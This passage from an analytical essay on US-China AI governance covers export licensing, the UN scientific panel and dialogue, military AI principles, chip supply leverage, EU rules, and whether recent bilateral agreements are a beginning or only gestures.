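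The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and the rules could do that if officials refused to license a model that helped people make weapons. The rules could also keep Americans from getting a valuable model. The draft alone doesn't show which use Beijing intends. China would give up little by adopting it, because most AI technology could still be exported freely and Chinese companies could keep publishing strong open-weight models.

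Each government describes its own controls as protection and treats the other's as a threat, as expected in a security dilemma. Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators agreed more American curbs would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient.

### The United Nations and other countries

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on what AI can do and its risks. It also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states. Neither deals with military AI or can give anyone orders. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

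Voting for the panel committed China to very little, but the panel includes both American and Chinese scientists. Governments that distrust each other's warnings might one day accept its findings about how likely people are to lose control of AI, as governments accepted scientists' findings about the ozone layer. This would matter a great deal if the two powers are in a stag hunt, where one sceptical government is enough to make both race.

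Other countries have gone further on military AI than either power. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed principles for using AI in war, including human responsibility for weapons. The United States and China declined. Nine months later, their leaders made each other a vaguer promise that excludes other countries and, according to the United States, cannot lead to global rules.

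Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply that the United States and China both need. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the American effort to keep chip-making equipment from China. These suppliers could instead use their position to support restraint, for example by requiring every buyer to register its chips. That would be risky, because they all depend on American protection and sell a great deal to China.

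Countries that only buy AI have some power too. Since August 2025, the European Union has imposed legal obligations on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever the companies are based, and they must test the most capable models for serious risks. A developer might leave Europe rather than comply, but it would lose a very large market. The members of the Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way when they refused to buy CFCs from countries that had not joined.

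Poorer countries have less to bargain with, but both powers want their business. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, while Washington hopes to sell the full American AI stack abroad. A country that both powers want as a customer could ask each of them for its safety test results and for a warning when something goes wrong. Australia might want these alerts because an American model entered its health statistics, but the alert channel links only the United States and China. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons got a promise of disarmament into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the nuclear powers have not kept it very well.

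### Beginnings or gestures

People who are encouraged by these agreements can point to the months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline of June 1963 required little of either government and did not reduce the number of missiles, yet the test ban followed within two months. Small agreements give officials practice in working together. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Ng that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something fairly easy, though he was talking about farm products. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks AI cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The warning in *Qiushi* three days before Shenzhen also suggests that Xi's words about human control may be more than politeness.

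The comparison with 1963 has weaknesses. The Cuban missile crisis had just frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, whereas Trump plays down the danger of AI. Their governments had also been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, so the hotline came near the end of a long effort. The Lima statement of 2024 is a closer precedent, and very little came of it in the following 18 months.

As of 2026, the agreements have left the competition untouched. None has required a company to delay a model or an army to give up a weapon, and both governments added to their technology controls while making the agreements. Sceptics conclude that the agreements are gestures, but the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 was worth having even though both countries went on building missiles long afterwards.

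The evidence so far fits both views. It counts against the strong claim that rival states with no government above them cannot cooperate on AI at all. It does not support the claim that either country has put humanity first, because neither has yet accepted an identifiable loss.

Some future acts would be easier to interpret. The two governments could easily publish a threshold for alerts and name the officials who answer them, so a failure to do so by the middle of 2027 would support the sceptics' view. So would a Chinese refusal to confirm the promise on military AI in writing. If the tariff truce collapses in January but the AI dialogue continues, that would suggest that both governments value the talks for their own sake.

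Either government would show more clearly that it puts humanity ahead of national interest by giving up an advantage. Washington could offer better access to chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that had failed a safety test, and share the results with the Americans. Sharing the results would be much stronger evidence than secrecy alone, because a government trying to win the race would also keep its best model secret but would not explain the model's faults to its rival. Either government could also use the new channel to report a serious accident that the other would probably never have discovered.
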